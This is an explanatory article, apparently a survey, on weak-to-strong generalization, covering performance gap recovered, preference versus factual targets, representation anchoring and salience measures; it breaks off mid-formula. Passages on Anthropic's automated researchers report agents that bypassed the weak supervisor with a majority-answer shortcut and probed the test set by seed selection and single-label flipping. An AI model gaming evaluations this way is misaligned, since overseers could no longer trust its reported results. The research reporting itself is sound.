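# Which concepts weak labels can draw out of a strong model

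## Strong models, weak labels and target concepts

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable language model to become more accurate than the less capable supervisor whose labels it was trained on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the first large study of it. The target concept is the property that the labels should convey, such as "this answer is correct" or "this answer is more helpful". In the study, strong models learned some target concepts from weak labels much better than others. The strongest models typically closed about half of the gap between their supervisor's score and their own best score on standard language benchmarks, but only about a tenth on human preferences between chatbot replies. Burns and colleagues did not explain this difference, and they listed what makes a concept easy or hard to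 elicit as an open question.

### What pretraining leaves in a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) a little better. Nobody marks which sentences are true or which words are nouns. The result is a base model, which only continues text. During fine-tuning, the parameters are adjusted in the same way on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers or labeled passages.

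Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference by comparing how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The fact was available to both models, but fine-tuning changed what the model did with it.

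Facts are the easy case, but a base model may also represent a concept that nobody has ever asked it to apply, because the concept helps with prediction. Keeping track of the plural subject helps predict the verb after "the keys to the cabinet", and registering that the last post in a forum thread contained a mistake helps predict the next post. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) formalizes this idea. It assumes that text arises from hidden variables that are human-interpretable concepts, such as tense, sentiment or topic. It derives from this assumption that next-token training produces internal representations close to a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those variables, given the text so far.

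Real text may not be generated so neatly, but measurements on real models point the same way. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at 19 pretraining checkpoints of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. These probes are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from the model's internal activations. The twelve properties included part of speech, type of named entity and the broad sense of a noun. From each probe's score, the researchers subtracted the score of a second probe trained on arbitrary labels, to remove any gain from memorizing individual words. The difference usually rose steadily through pretraining, although the training objective does not involve parts of speech.

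A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Wang and colleagues state explicitly, not that the model relies on it. To test reliance, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by deleting the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Parts of speech are also very different from honesty or helpfulness, so evidence about parts of speech is only weak evidence about concepts like those.

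### The supervision problem and its laboratory version

Companies steer today's assistants largely by having people rate the model's outputs and training it to produce more of what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and no reviewer can tell whether it follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same worry and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

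The problem is hard to study directly because nobody can score a model on work that people can't judge. Burns and colleagues therefore use an analogous setup in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger model for the system that exceeds human judgement. The experimenters have the correct answers throughout. For each task, they do the following.

1. Train a weak supervisor. They fine-tune a small model on gold labels, the labels that count as correct for scoring, and have it label a new set of examples.
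2. Train a strong student. They fine-tune a larger model on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train a strong ceiling. They fine-tune the same larger model on gold labels, to find out how well it can do when the supervision is as good as possible.

The supervisor has to label examples whose gold labels it has not seen, or it could simply repeat them from memory. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, split their training data in two for this reason, one half with gold labels for the supervisor and the other for the supervisor to relabel. All three models then face the same test examples, and the three scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

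PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling's score − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test examples right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

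PGR is unreliable when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. In one comparison by Le and colleagues, a training method reached a PGR of 1,537.5%, meaning the student's gain over the supervisor was more than fifteen times the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A ratio that large is only possible when the gap is tiny, and it shows almost nothing about how well the student learned the target concept. PGR is safest to read alongside the three underlying scores.

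PGR also measures the student's final performance, not how the student reached it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chat model with half a billion parameters to supervise a base model with four billion. They used three kinds of label: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a maths problem was right, and whether a piece of code was right. On the chat preferences, the best method that two of the researchers could tune in a week reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude reached 0.97 in five days. But on the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entry. A high PGR obtained that way would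 not be evidence that the weak labels had conveyed anything.

### Eliciting a concept and teaching one

It is not obvious that a student should ever beat its supervisor, because training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should reproduce those labels perfectly, including the errors, for a PGR of zero. They expect better because the supervisor may not have to teach the concept, which would mean building a new representation in the student. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to elicit that concept, which means getting the model to apply it.

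Lambert holds a similar view of fine-tuning in general, and cites the second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. But Lambert says this view probably holds for light fine-tuning and not for the newest frontier models, which go through long and expensive reinforcement learning after pretraining. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making behaviours a model can already reach more likely from enlarging the set of behaviours it can reach. It argues that fine-tuning on demonstrations can do either, so the training method alone doesn't determine which one happens.

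Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and a missing one can give identical scores before fine-tuning, and that both scores can climb as examples accumulate. They propose measuring information instead. Their measure, the excess description length, starts with the model's prediction loss on each label just before it trains on that example, subtracts the finished model's average loss on new examples, and sums the differences over the training set. The total estimates how many bits of generally useful structure have passed from the labels into the parameters. Eliciting a latent capability may take very few bits, enough to single out one of the many things the model can already do, whereas a missing capability has to come from the labels. Donoway and colleagues define the measure precisely, prove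 its basic properties and work through toy models, but their work does not yet show how much of a given weak-to-strong result was elicitation.

The best evidence for that comes from varying the amount of pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took published snapshots from throughout the pretraining of two models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and used each as a student. Models of about one billion parameters supplied the weak labels, which concerned the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies. Students from the earliest snapshots (roughly the first fifteen, for Pythia) failed to beat the supervisor. Later students beat it by a margin that grew and eventually levelled off.

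Yao and colleagues froze the body of the student and trained only a linear layer on top, so the weak labels could reweight the features learned in pretraining but could not create new ones. Any improvement from one snapshot to the next therefore came from pretraining. When fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, weak labels can both elicit existing features and teach new ones. Yao and colleagues also found that a student's accuracy closely tracked how well a linear probe could read the target from the same snapshot, but a strong correlation is expected because their student was itself a linear readout.

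The laboratory experiments may also overstate how well weak supervision would work on a system more capable than people, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues give. First, pretraining text contains people doing many of the test tasks, which could make those abilities unusually easy to elicit, whereas a more capable system would have abilities that no text displays. Second, such a system would probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, while today's students had no comparable training in predicting a small model's errors. Training could therefore be more likely to produce a student that copies its supervisor in the future than it is now. A computer vision experiment partially checks the first concern. In it, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised models that had never seen a classification label in pretraining, and these students still did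 much better than AlexNet.

### Preferences and reward models

To train an assistant on human preferences, a company shows people a prompt with two or more candidate replies and records which they prefer. The resulting data are triples of a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and reply. They then use that score as the signal for training the assistant by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward model predicted the human choice, and did not carry out the reinforcement learning.

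The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a probability of about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to people's actual choice, which raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's.

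Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw output as an absolute measure of quality. The only change in the weak-to-strong version is that the strong student learns to match probabilities from a weak supervisor, itself a reward model, instead of human verdicts. For each pair, the supervisor gives a probability, such as 0.7 that A is better.

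### Where the gold label comes from

A factual target has a correct answer that does not depend on who labels it. For example, a labeller can be wrong about whether a move is the best one in a chess position. With a preference target, the gold label is itself a human judgement. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, for which two chatbots wrote quite different poems. Two people can prefer different poems without either being mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

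This changes how to interpret PGR. A student that disagrees with the gold label on a chess puzzle is wrong, but one that disagrees on a pair of poems may have missed what people value, or may have chosen the label another annotator would have given. PGR counts both as errors.

The distinction is one of degree, and it does not neatly separate the tasks in Burns and colleagues' 2023 study. The study's 22 language benchmarks include datasets on ethics and sentiment, where the gold labels also rest on somebody's judgement. Preferences depend partly on facts, since a reply that gets the president's name wrong is less helpful for that reason. The balance of fact and judgement varies from one pair of replies to the next.

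### A neighbouring science of measurement

Psychologists have long used psychometrics, the study of how to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety and personality, from people's answers to tests and questionnaires. An attribute that researchers infer from responses rather than observe is called a construct. A latent trait is an unobserved variable assumed to produce the pattern in a set of answers or ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects the thing measured rather than error. A psychologist with a new anxiety questionnaire has to ask whether its items reflect one attribute or several, whether that attribute is anxiety or just a readiness to complain, and how consistent the scores would be if the same people answered again. Anyone who trains a model on ratings of helpfulness has to ask the same questions about the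 ratings, and also whether the model will learn the attribute the raters had in mind. The Bradley-Terry model already takes this approach. As Lambert describes it, each item has a latent strength, and people's choices are noisy evidence of it.

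## The evidence that preference targets transfer worse

The claim that human preferences are hard to convey through weak labels began with a single comparison. Burns and colleagues tested their procedure on 22 public language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the preference comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Every student was a base model from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

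In the simplest version, called naive fine-tuning, the student trains on the unmodified weak labels. On the language benchmarks, naive students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor had many orders of magnitude less compute. PGR rose with the size of both models, and the earlier figure of about half is for the largest students. On the ChatGPT comparisons, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

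The remedies that worked also differed by task. One was an extra loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another was bootstrapping, in which a weak model supervises a somewhat larger one, which then supervises a still larger one. Bootstrapping helped a good deal on chess, slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on the ChatGPT comparisons. Burns and colleagues list as an open problem why results were "relatively strong" on natural language processing datasets but "relatively poor" with reward models.

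### Subjective and objective targets

One possible answer is that preferences are subjective. If subjectivity were the cause, objective targets should transfer well and subjective ones badly.

The chess results are a problem for this explanation. The student had to name the best first move in a puzzle, which is a highly objective target, yet PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. PGR passed 40% only when supervisor and student were close in size, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

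A falling PGR does not always mean that larger students learn less, because the ceiling usually rises with the student. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. A more capable student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%. On chess, however, the accuracy of students with the smallest supervisors hardly changed with student size. The models could already play because their pretraining data included games by strong players, and fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some of them solve fewer puzzles than before.

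The language benchmarks include targets of both kinds, but the published results don't allow a second test. Four of the datasets come from a collection called ETHICS and concern justice, duty, virtue and utility. Two involve judging whether a film review or a tweet is positive, and others involve answering science questions or checking whether a passage supports an answer. If subjective targets transfer worse, the ethics and sentiment datasets should lag behind the rest. Burns and colleagues plot every dataset separately, but for confidentiality they replaced the names with numbers in a random order, so readers can see that some datasets did much better than others but not which ones.

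The non-profit research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment on the same benchmarks with open models, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. On the other four, supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. Three of those four were ETHICS datasets, so most of the ethics data drops out of the comparison. A model as small as the supervisor is unlikely to have near-perfect moral judgement, so those three datasets may contain cues that give the answer away. EleutherAI also found that results varied strongly between datasets, so an average over "language tasks" covers a wide range of outcomes even without preference data.

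### What else differed between the tasks

Burns and colleagues did not design their three tasks as a controlled comparison, and the target was far from the only thing that changed.

| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's output | One of two classes | A written move | A score for each reply |
| Weak label | A probability | The supervisor's top move | A probability |
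| Passes through the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, judged by the weak labels | No | No |
| Data | Public datasets | Public puzzles | A private mixture |
| Largest student in the headline comparison | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A GPT-3.5-level model |

The texts also differed in length. Some benchmark questions are about a single sentence, such as whether it is grammatical, while a ChatGPT example contains a whole conversation and two replies. The data came from different sources as well. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining text contained questions much like those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions. A private collection of ranked chatbot replies has no obvious counterpart on the web.

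Some of these differences look too small to explain a gap of 40 points. One is early stopping, which means ending training before the student starts to copy its supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point as judged by gold labels raised PGR by about 15 points over training to the end, and by about 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels. Stopping by the weak labels, the method actually used, therefore added roughly 5 points. On the ChatGPT comparisons, even ideal stopping added only about 5.

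Student size is also unlikely to explain the lower reward modelling score. Larger students did better on the language benchmarks, so using a smaller student for reward modelling could have lowered the score. But PGR on the ChatGPT comparisons barely improved as students grew, and it was low even when the supervisor and student were similar in size.

Burns and colleagues did raise PGR by other means. An extra round of next-token training on the conversations, without the preference labels, added 10 to 20 points, and combining this with ideal stopping brought PGR to 30–40%. They call that competitive with the other two tasks, which is a little generous, since ideal stopping requires gold labels and would have helped the language benchmarks too. Still, the extra training didn't make the labels any less subjective, so subjectivity alone cannot have kept PGR at 10%.

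### Preference datasets that anyone can use

Le and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on six public preference datasets. Three concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpfulness half of a collection from Anthropic), and three concern harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the other half of Anthropic's collection). In one pair of models, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. In the other pair, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion.

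The Llama students' PGR was far higher than the 10% in the 2023 study. With naive training and held-out test comparisons from the same dataset, PGR was 32% on HelpSteer3, 73% on UltraFeedback and 99% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. On the harmlessness datasets, it ranged from 56% to 146%. A PGR above 100% means the student beat a model of the same size trained on gold labels, which can happen if the gold labels are noisy.

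These results show that preferences don't always transfer badly, but the conditions were easier than in the OpenAI study. The Llama student was an "instruct" model, which Meta had already trained to give replies that people like, whereas Burns and colleagues started from base models. The supervisor was also much closer to the ceiling, at two to five points below it. And the gold labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings, so a student that learns them has learned GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

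The Qwen students did worse, scoring below their supervisor on three of the six datasets, by as much as three points on HelpSteer3. The same target and labelling procedure can therefore give opposite results with a different pair of models.

The six datasets also allow a rough check on the effect of text length. Among the helpfulness datasets, HelpSteer3 has the longest texts, with prompts averaging 565 tokens and preferred replies 389. Anthropic's has the shortest, averaging 162 and 56 tokens, and UltraFeedback falls in between. In both model families, students gained most over their supervisor on Anthropic's data and least on HelpSteer3, which is what we would expect if long texts make a target harder to convey.

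However, the amount of training data follows the same order. Students trained on nearly 58,000 weakly labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, about 27,000 from UltraFeedback and fewer than 9,000 from HelpSteer3. RAIL has short texts but supplied only about 4,000 pairs, and it gave the smallest gain of the three harmlessness datasets in both model families. This hints that the number of examples matters more than their length, though six datasets are too few to settle it.

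### When the gap is too small to measure

The PGR of 1,537.5% mentioned earlier comes from these experiments. A Qwen student was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence term that Burns and colleagues had introduced. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 89.20% and the ceiling 88.05%, so

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

The test set has 1,222 comparisons, so 0.08 points is one comparison. On average, then, the student got about fifteen more right than its supervisor, and the ceiling got about one more.

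The result is also very sensitive to chance. Le and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the ceiling's score had a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If the ceiling had scored one standard deviation higher, PGR would have been 246%. One standard deviation lower would have put the ceiling below the supervisor, making the denominator negative and PGR −362%. In either case, the student would still have beaten its supervisor by 1.23 points.

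A small change *e* in the ceiling's score shifts PGR by roughly −PGR × *e* / gap, where the gap is the ceiling's score minus the supervisor's. The shift is small when the gap is large. For example, the Llama ceiling on HelpSteer3 was 5.31 points above the supervisor, and raising or lowering it by one standard deviation changes PGR from 32% to 30% or 35%, respectively.

On many preference datasets, even a strong model trained on gold labels scores only slightly higher than a weak one. For the Qwen models, the gap was under one point on four of the six datasets. PGR is close to meaningless on those datasets, and averaging it with PGR from benchmarks with wide gaps would distort the comparison of how well preferences transfer, in either direction. Le and colleagues therefore also report the student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points.

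### From one preference dataset to another

A student can do well on new examples from its own training dataset by learning patterns specific to that dataset instead of a general idea of helpfulness. To check for this, Le and colleagues tested each student on the two other datasets in the same category, with no further training.

Some of the drops were steep. After naive training on HelpSteer3, the Llama student chose the preferred reply 75.7% of the time on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, little better than chance. The same model scored 72.6% when trained on gold labels from Anthropic's data. Another Llama student, trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, beat its supervisor by three points on that data but did no better than it on RAIL.

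Le and colleagues conclude that success on the training dataset can hide failure elsewhere. Their accuracy figures support this if failure means falling short of what the strong model could do, but not if it means doing worse than the supervisor. In 24 transfers to unfamiliar datasets, naive students beat their supervisor 22 times, tied once and lost once by 0.04 points. Their average lead over the supervisor was about 2.4 points on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.2 on the dataset they had trained on. The supervisors also transferred badly.

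To measure how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the weak labels, Le and colleagues also tested strong models trained on gold labels from the original dataset. On average, naive students scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on gold labels from the dataset used for testing. Models trained on the original dataset's gold labels still fell 5.22 points short, so weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points. Most of the shortfall comes from differences between the datasets' preferences. The datasets vary in their prompts, reply style and instructions to judges, and Le and colleagues did not try to separate these influences.

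Fully supervised reward models have similar trouble. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 of them on pairs of replies that differ in style but not in correctness, using a range of preferences. The best model picked the right reply about 70% of the time. Weak supervision can also fail on tasks with a correct answer, such as image classification. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had weak classifiers trained on ordinary photographs label corrupted ones for a strong student. The student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. This failure is not quite the same as the one Le and colleagues found, because the supervisor was labelling unfamiliar material, whereas Le and colleagues changed only the test material.

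### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels pulls a student's internal representations towards features of the training dataset and away from more general ones acquired earlier. Their remedy, which they call representation anchoring, penalizes this movement. During training they keep a frozen copy of the original strong model and run it on the same replies. For each token in a reply, they measure the squared distance between the student's activations in its final layer and the frozen model's. They then minimize

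loss = weak-label loss + λ × average squared distance

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the student changes, and they discard the frozen copy once training ends.

For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised the gain over the supervisor from 1.7 points to 3.6 on HelpSteer3, from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. On average across all the transfers, it cut the part of the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. It increased training time by about 14%.

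Anchoring did not work everywhere. With anchoring, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which was worse than with naive training. A stronger penalty usually lowered accuracy too, so the student does need to move somewhat from its starting point. The gains from anchoring are consistent with weak labels being able to damage useful representations, but they don't prove it, because the penalty also limits how much the student can change in general. Le and colleagues tested simpler limits, such as stopping early or training fewer parameters, and these recovered only part of the benefit. On UltraFeedback, penalizing changes to the parameters themselves did better than anchoring, but it did worse on the other two datasets.

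### Safety, toxicity and legal reasoning

If preferences are an exception, other targets that matter for alignment might be too. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tested three such targets in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, using very small models, mostly two sizes of GPT-2.

In the safety task, the models classified prompts as safe or unsafe. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so PGR was 0.18. Combining the votes of several supervisors improved the labels slightly, but PGR was still only 0.17. The unsafe prompts came mainly from existing collections of attacks, while the researchers had ChatGPT write additional safe ones, so a model could separate the classes partly by recognizing the prompt's source.

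For toxicity, the models had to continue a piece of text, and an automated service called Perspective scored how toxic the continuation was. Lower is better. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200. Ye and colleagues print a PGR of 0.373, but their own formula gives

(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.627

The printed figure is the share of the gap that the student failed to recover. Once this is corrected, the student recovered more than three times as much of the gap on toxicity as on safety, although people often disagree about what counts as toxic. That comparison is weak evidence, because one task is classification and the other is writing, and the gold standard for toxicity is another program's score. Ye and colleagues also report that the student outperformed its supervisor on the legal task, which was to judge whether an extract from a privacy policy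 was relevant to a question. Their results show that weak labels can help on all three targets, at least in small models, but are too limited to rank the targets by difficulty.

### The same models on chat, maths and code

Wen and colleagues, whose automated researchers appeared in the previous section, provide the closest thing to a fair comparison between preferences and facts. They used the same supervisor and student for all three tasks and made each task a choice between two labels. The chat comparisons came from two versions of HelpSteer, the maths problems from a large public collection and the programming problems from a set graded by difficulty. They also prepared a test for each task on less familiar material, such as harder programming problems. The chat PGR of 0.23 covers both familiar and unfamiliar test data.

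With this arrangement, the advantage of factual targets largely disappears. Wen and colleagues tuned five existing methods by hand, including plain training on weak labels, and most reached a PGR of only about 0.2 across the three tasks. Whether a program is correct is a factual matter, but the best hand-tuned result on code was roughly the same as the best on chat preferences.

We should be careful with this result because Wen and colleagues deliberately made the tasks hard and removed shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. Their maths and code tasks are much more demanding than most of the 22 benchmarks in the OpenAI study. Factual targets may have transferred as poorly as preferences because the facts were difficult. If so, difficulty was also part of the original contrast between facts and preferences, and easy factual benchmarks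 are poor evidence about facts in general.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel as automated researchers, reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat preferences. This took a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues also applied the best method to the other tasks, allowing changes to its settings but not its design. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, both lower than on preferences.

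That ranking is biased in favour of preferences, because the agents developed their methods on the chat task and could check their score on its test set as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Unlimited feedback can inflate a score even without cheating, so 0.97 is probably too high an estimate for fresh data. The maths and code figures are more trustworthy because the agents did not develop their methods on those tasks.

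Wen and colleagues tested another of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method had reached 0.78 on the chat task, but here it raised accuracy by only half a point, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the method identified in the technical account is the lower-scoring one, so the method that reached 0.97 may still be untested at that scale.

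The method corrects doubtful weak labels by prompting the strong base model, before any fine-tuning, to choose the better of two replies. It failed on the production data because the base model's preference for one reply over the other was too slight to be much use for correcting labels. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they prompted the model, which had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

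The agents' second method had failed on code for much the same reason. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code, where the student's untrained guesses were much less accurate.

Burns and colleagues' finding therefore holds for base models trained naively on one company's comparisons, but the later work does not support extending it to preferences in general. None of these studies changed only whether the target was a fact or a judgement while keeping the texts, number of labels and difficulty the same. Wen and colleagues could trace two failures, one with a factual target and one with preferences. In both, the student had little usable grasp of the target before training. Both methods were designed to rely on that grasp, so these cases cannot show that ordinary fine-tuning depends on it equally. They do suggest that what the student already represents is a more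 promising explanation than whether the target is subjective.

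## What it means for a model to represent a concept crisply

If weak labels work best for concepts that the student already represents well, researchers should be able to test how well a model represents a concept before training it on those labels. Burns and colleagues call this property salience. They expect a concept to be easier to elicit when it is salient to the strong model, but they do not define the term, and they list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open problem. Informally, a concept is salient to a model if the model readily uses it with little or no instruction. Researchers have measured salience in at least four ways, which can give opposite results for the same concept.

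### Four measures of salience

The most direct measure is accuracy with a bare prompt. The researcher describes the task without giving solved examples and compares the model's answers with the gold labels. For instance, the prompt might contain a question and a proposed answer and end with "I think this claim is", and the researcher checks whether "True" or "False" is the more likely next word. A high score means that naming the concept is enough to elicit it, but a low score is harder to interpret because a base model may represent the concept well but not continue the prompt as intended.

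Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven of their language benchmarks. It worked poorly for most model sizes, with or without five solved examples in the prompt. For the largest models, however, prompting with five gold-labeled examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. Burns and colleagues suspect that the overlap between benchmark questions and pretraining text helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning.

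A linear probe looks inside the model instead. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. If h is the list for the last token of the text, a probe for a yes-or-no concept computes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and the language model stays frozen. If the probe does well on new examples, the concept corresponds roughly to a single direction in the space of activations, which is one reasonable sense of a "crisp" representation.

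Accuracy alone does not show how hard the probe had to work. *SocioProbe* (2022), a study of what language models learn about sociodemographics, used probes with two layers, and critics of probing point out that a complex probe may owe its score to its own complexity. Probes can also memorize, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) notes. Both studies therefore turned to a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) that measures effort as well as accuracy. The researcher splits the labelled examples into blocks, trains a probe on the first block and records its loss on the second, then trains on the first two and records the loss on the third, and so on. For a yes-or-no concept,

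description length = number of labels in the first block + total loss on all later blocks, in bits

Suppose probes for two concepts both reach 95% accuracy, one after 50 labels and the other after 5,000. The first concept has a much shorter description length, because its probe makes mistakes that add many bits only on the earliest blocks of labels.

We can also measure effort by counting the labels the model itself needs before it performs well. *Bits That Count* does this with excess description length, the measure Donoway and colleagues defined. It finds that when training elicits a capability instead of teaching it, a few bits of information in a single example can often bring a model to a large fraction of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts parameters instead. Training as few as 10 to 100 of a language model's parameters,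 chosen at random, could recover up to half of the performance gap.

The last measure is how well a model predicts each label from the others. A researcher puts a set of labelled examples in the prompt, hides one label, and records the probability the model gives it. The probability is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model picks up easily. This is the only one of the four measures that doesn't need gold labels, since a researcher can apply it to any set of labels, right or wrong.

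### What weak training does to a representation

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of their strong models for some of the language benchmarks. With gold labels, the probes averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 82%. By this measure, the concepts are only partly salient, although prompting had suggested that many such tasks are easy to elicit from a large model.

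They then fine-tuned the models on weak labels before training a probe with gold labels. The probe's accuracy rose to 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the two earlier figures. It was also clearly more accurate than the weakly trained students' own answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, even where the student's output was wrong.

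A probe's accuracy on a concept can also rise while the model's behaviour relies on that concept less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* found that methods meant to stop a model relying on a bias can make that bias easier to extract.

The final probe needs gold labels, so weak supervision could not achieve the 78% result by itself. Burns and colleagues suggest first using weak labels to make the concept more linear, then eliciting it with a simple linear method. Their experiment shows that the first step can work. It also means that a concept's salience can change during training, so a measurement taken beforehand may be out of date by the end.

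Their other experiment tried to raise salience. Earlier research had found that a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment. Burns and colleagues wanted a similar effect for preferences, which is why they did the extra next-token training on the ChatGPT comparisons that raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. The training text included the replies that people had ranked worst but left out the rankings. The ceiling model received the same extra training, so the gain was not simply due to a better base model.

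There are two reasons to be cautious about the salience explanation. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have exposed the student to better answers than it would have produced itself. Also, the only evidence that preferences became more salient is the rise in PGR, which salience was supposed to explain. Probing for preferences before and after the extra training would have tested this more directly.

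*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a linear readout to a frozen model that processes images and text. The readout learns to judge quality without human preference labels, from examples that the researchers deliberately altered. It has only 2,048 parameters in the version with a two-billion-parameter model. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it equals or beats GPT-4o on three benchmarks for reward models. However, the direction it learns depends on how the researchers alter the examples, and its rank on the benchmarks did not predict how well it picked the best of several candidate outputs. A direction can therefore be easy to find and score well on benchmarks without quite matching the concept people wanted.

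### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) turns the fourth measure into a way of labelling data. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a base model, a task description and unlabelled examples, and searches for the labels that the model can best predict from one another. ICM uses no weak supervisor, so it tests an extreme form of the elicitation idea. If a concept is salient enough, a model should be able to label examples of it without any outside labels.

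Let D be a set of examples x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …. The mutual predictability of the labels is

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples in D)

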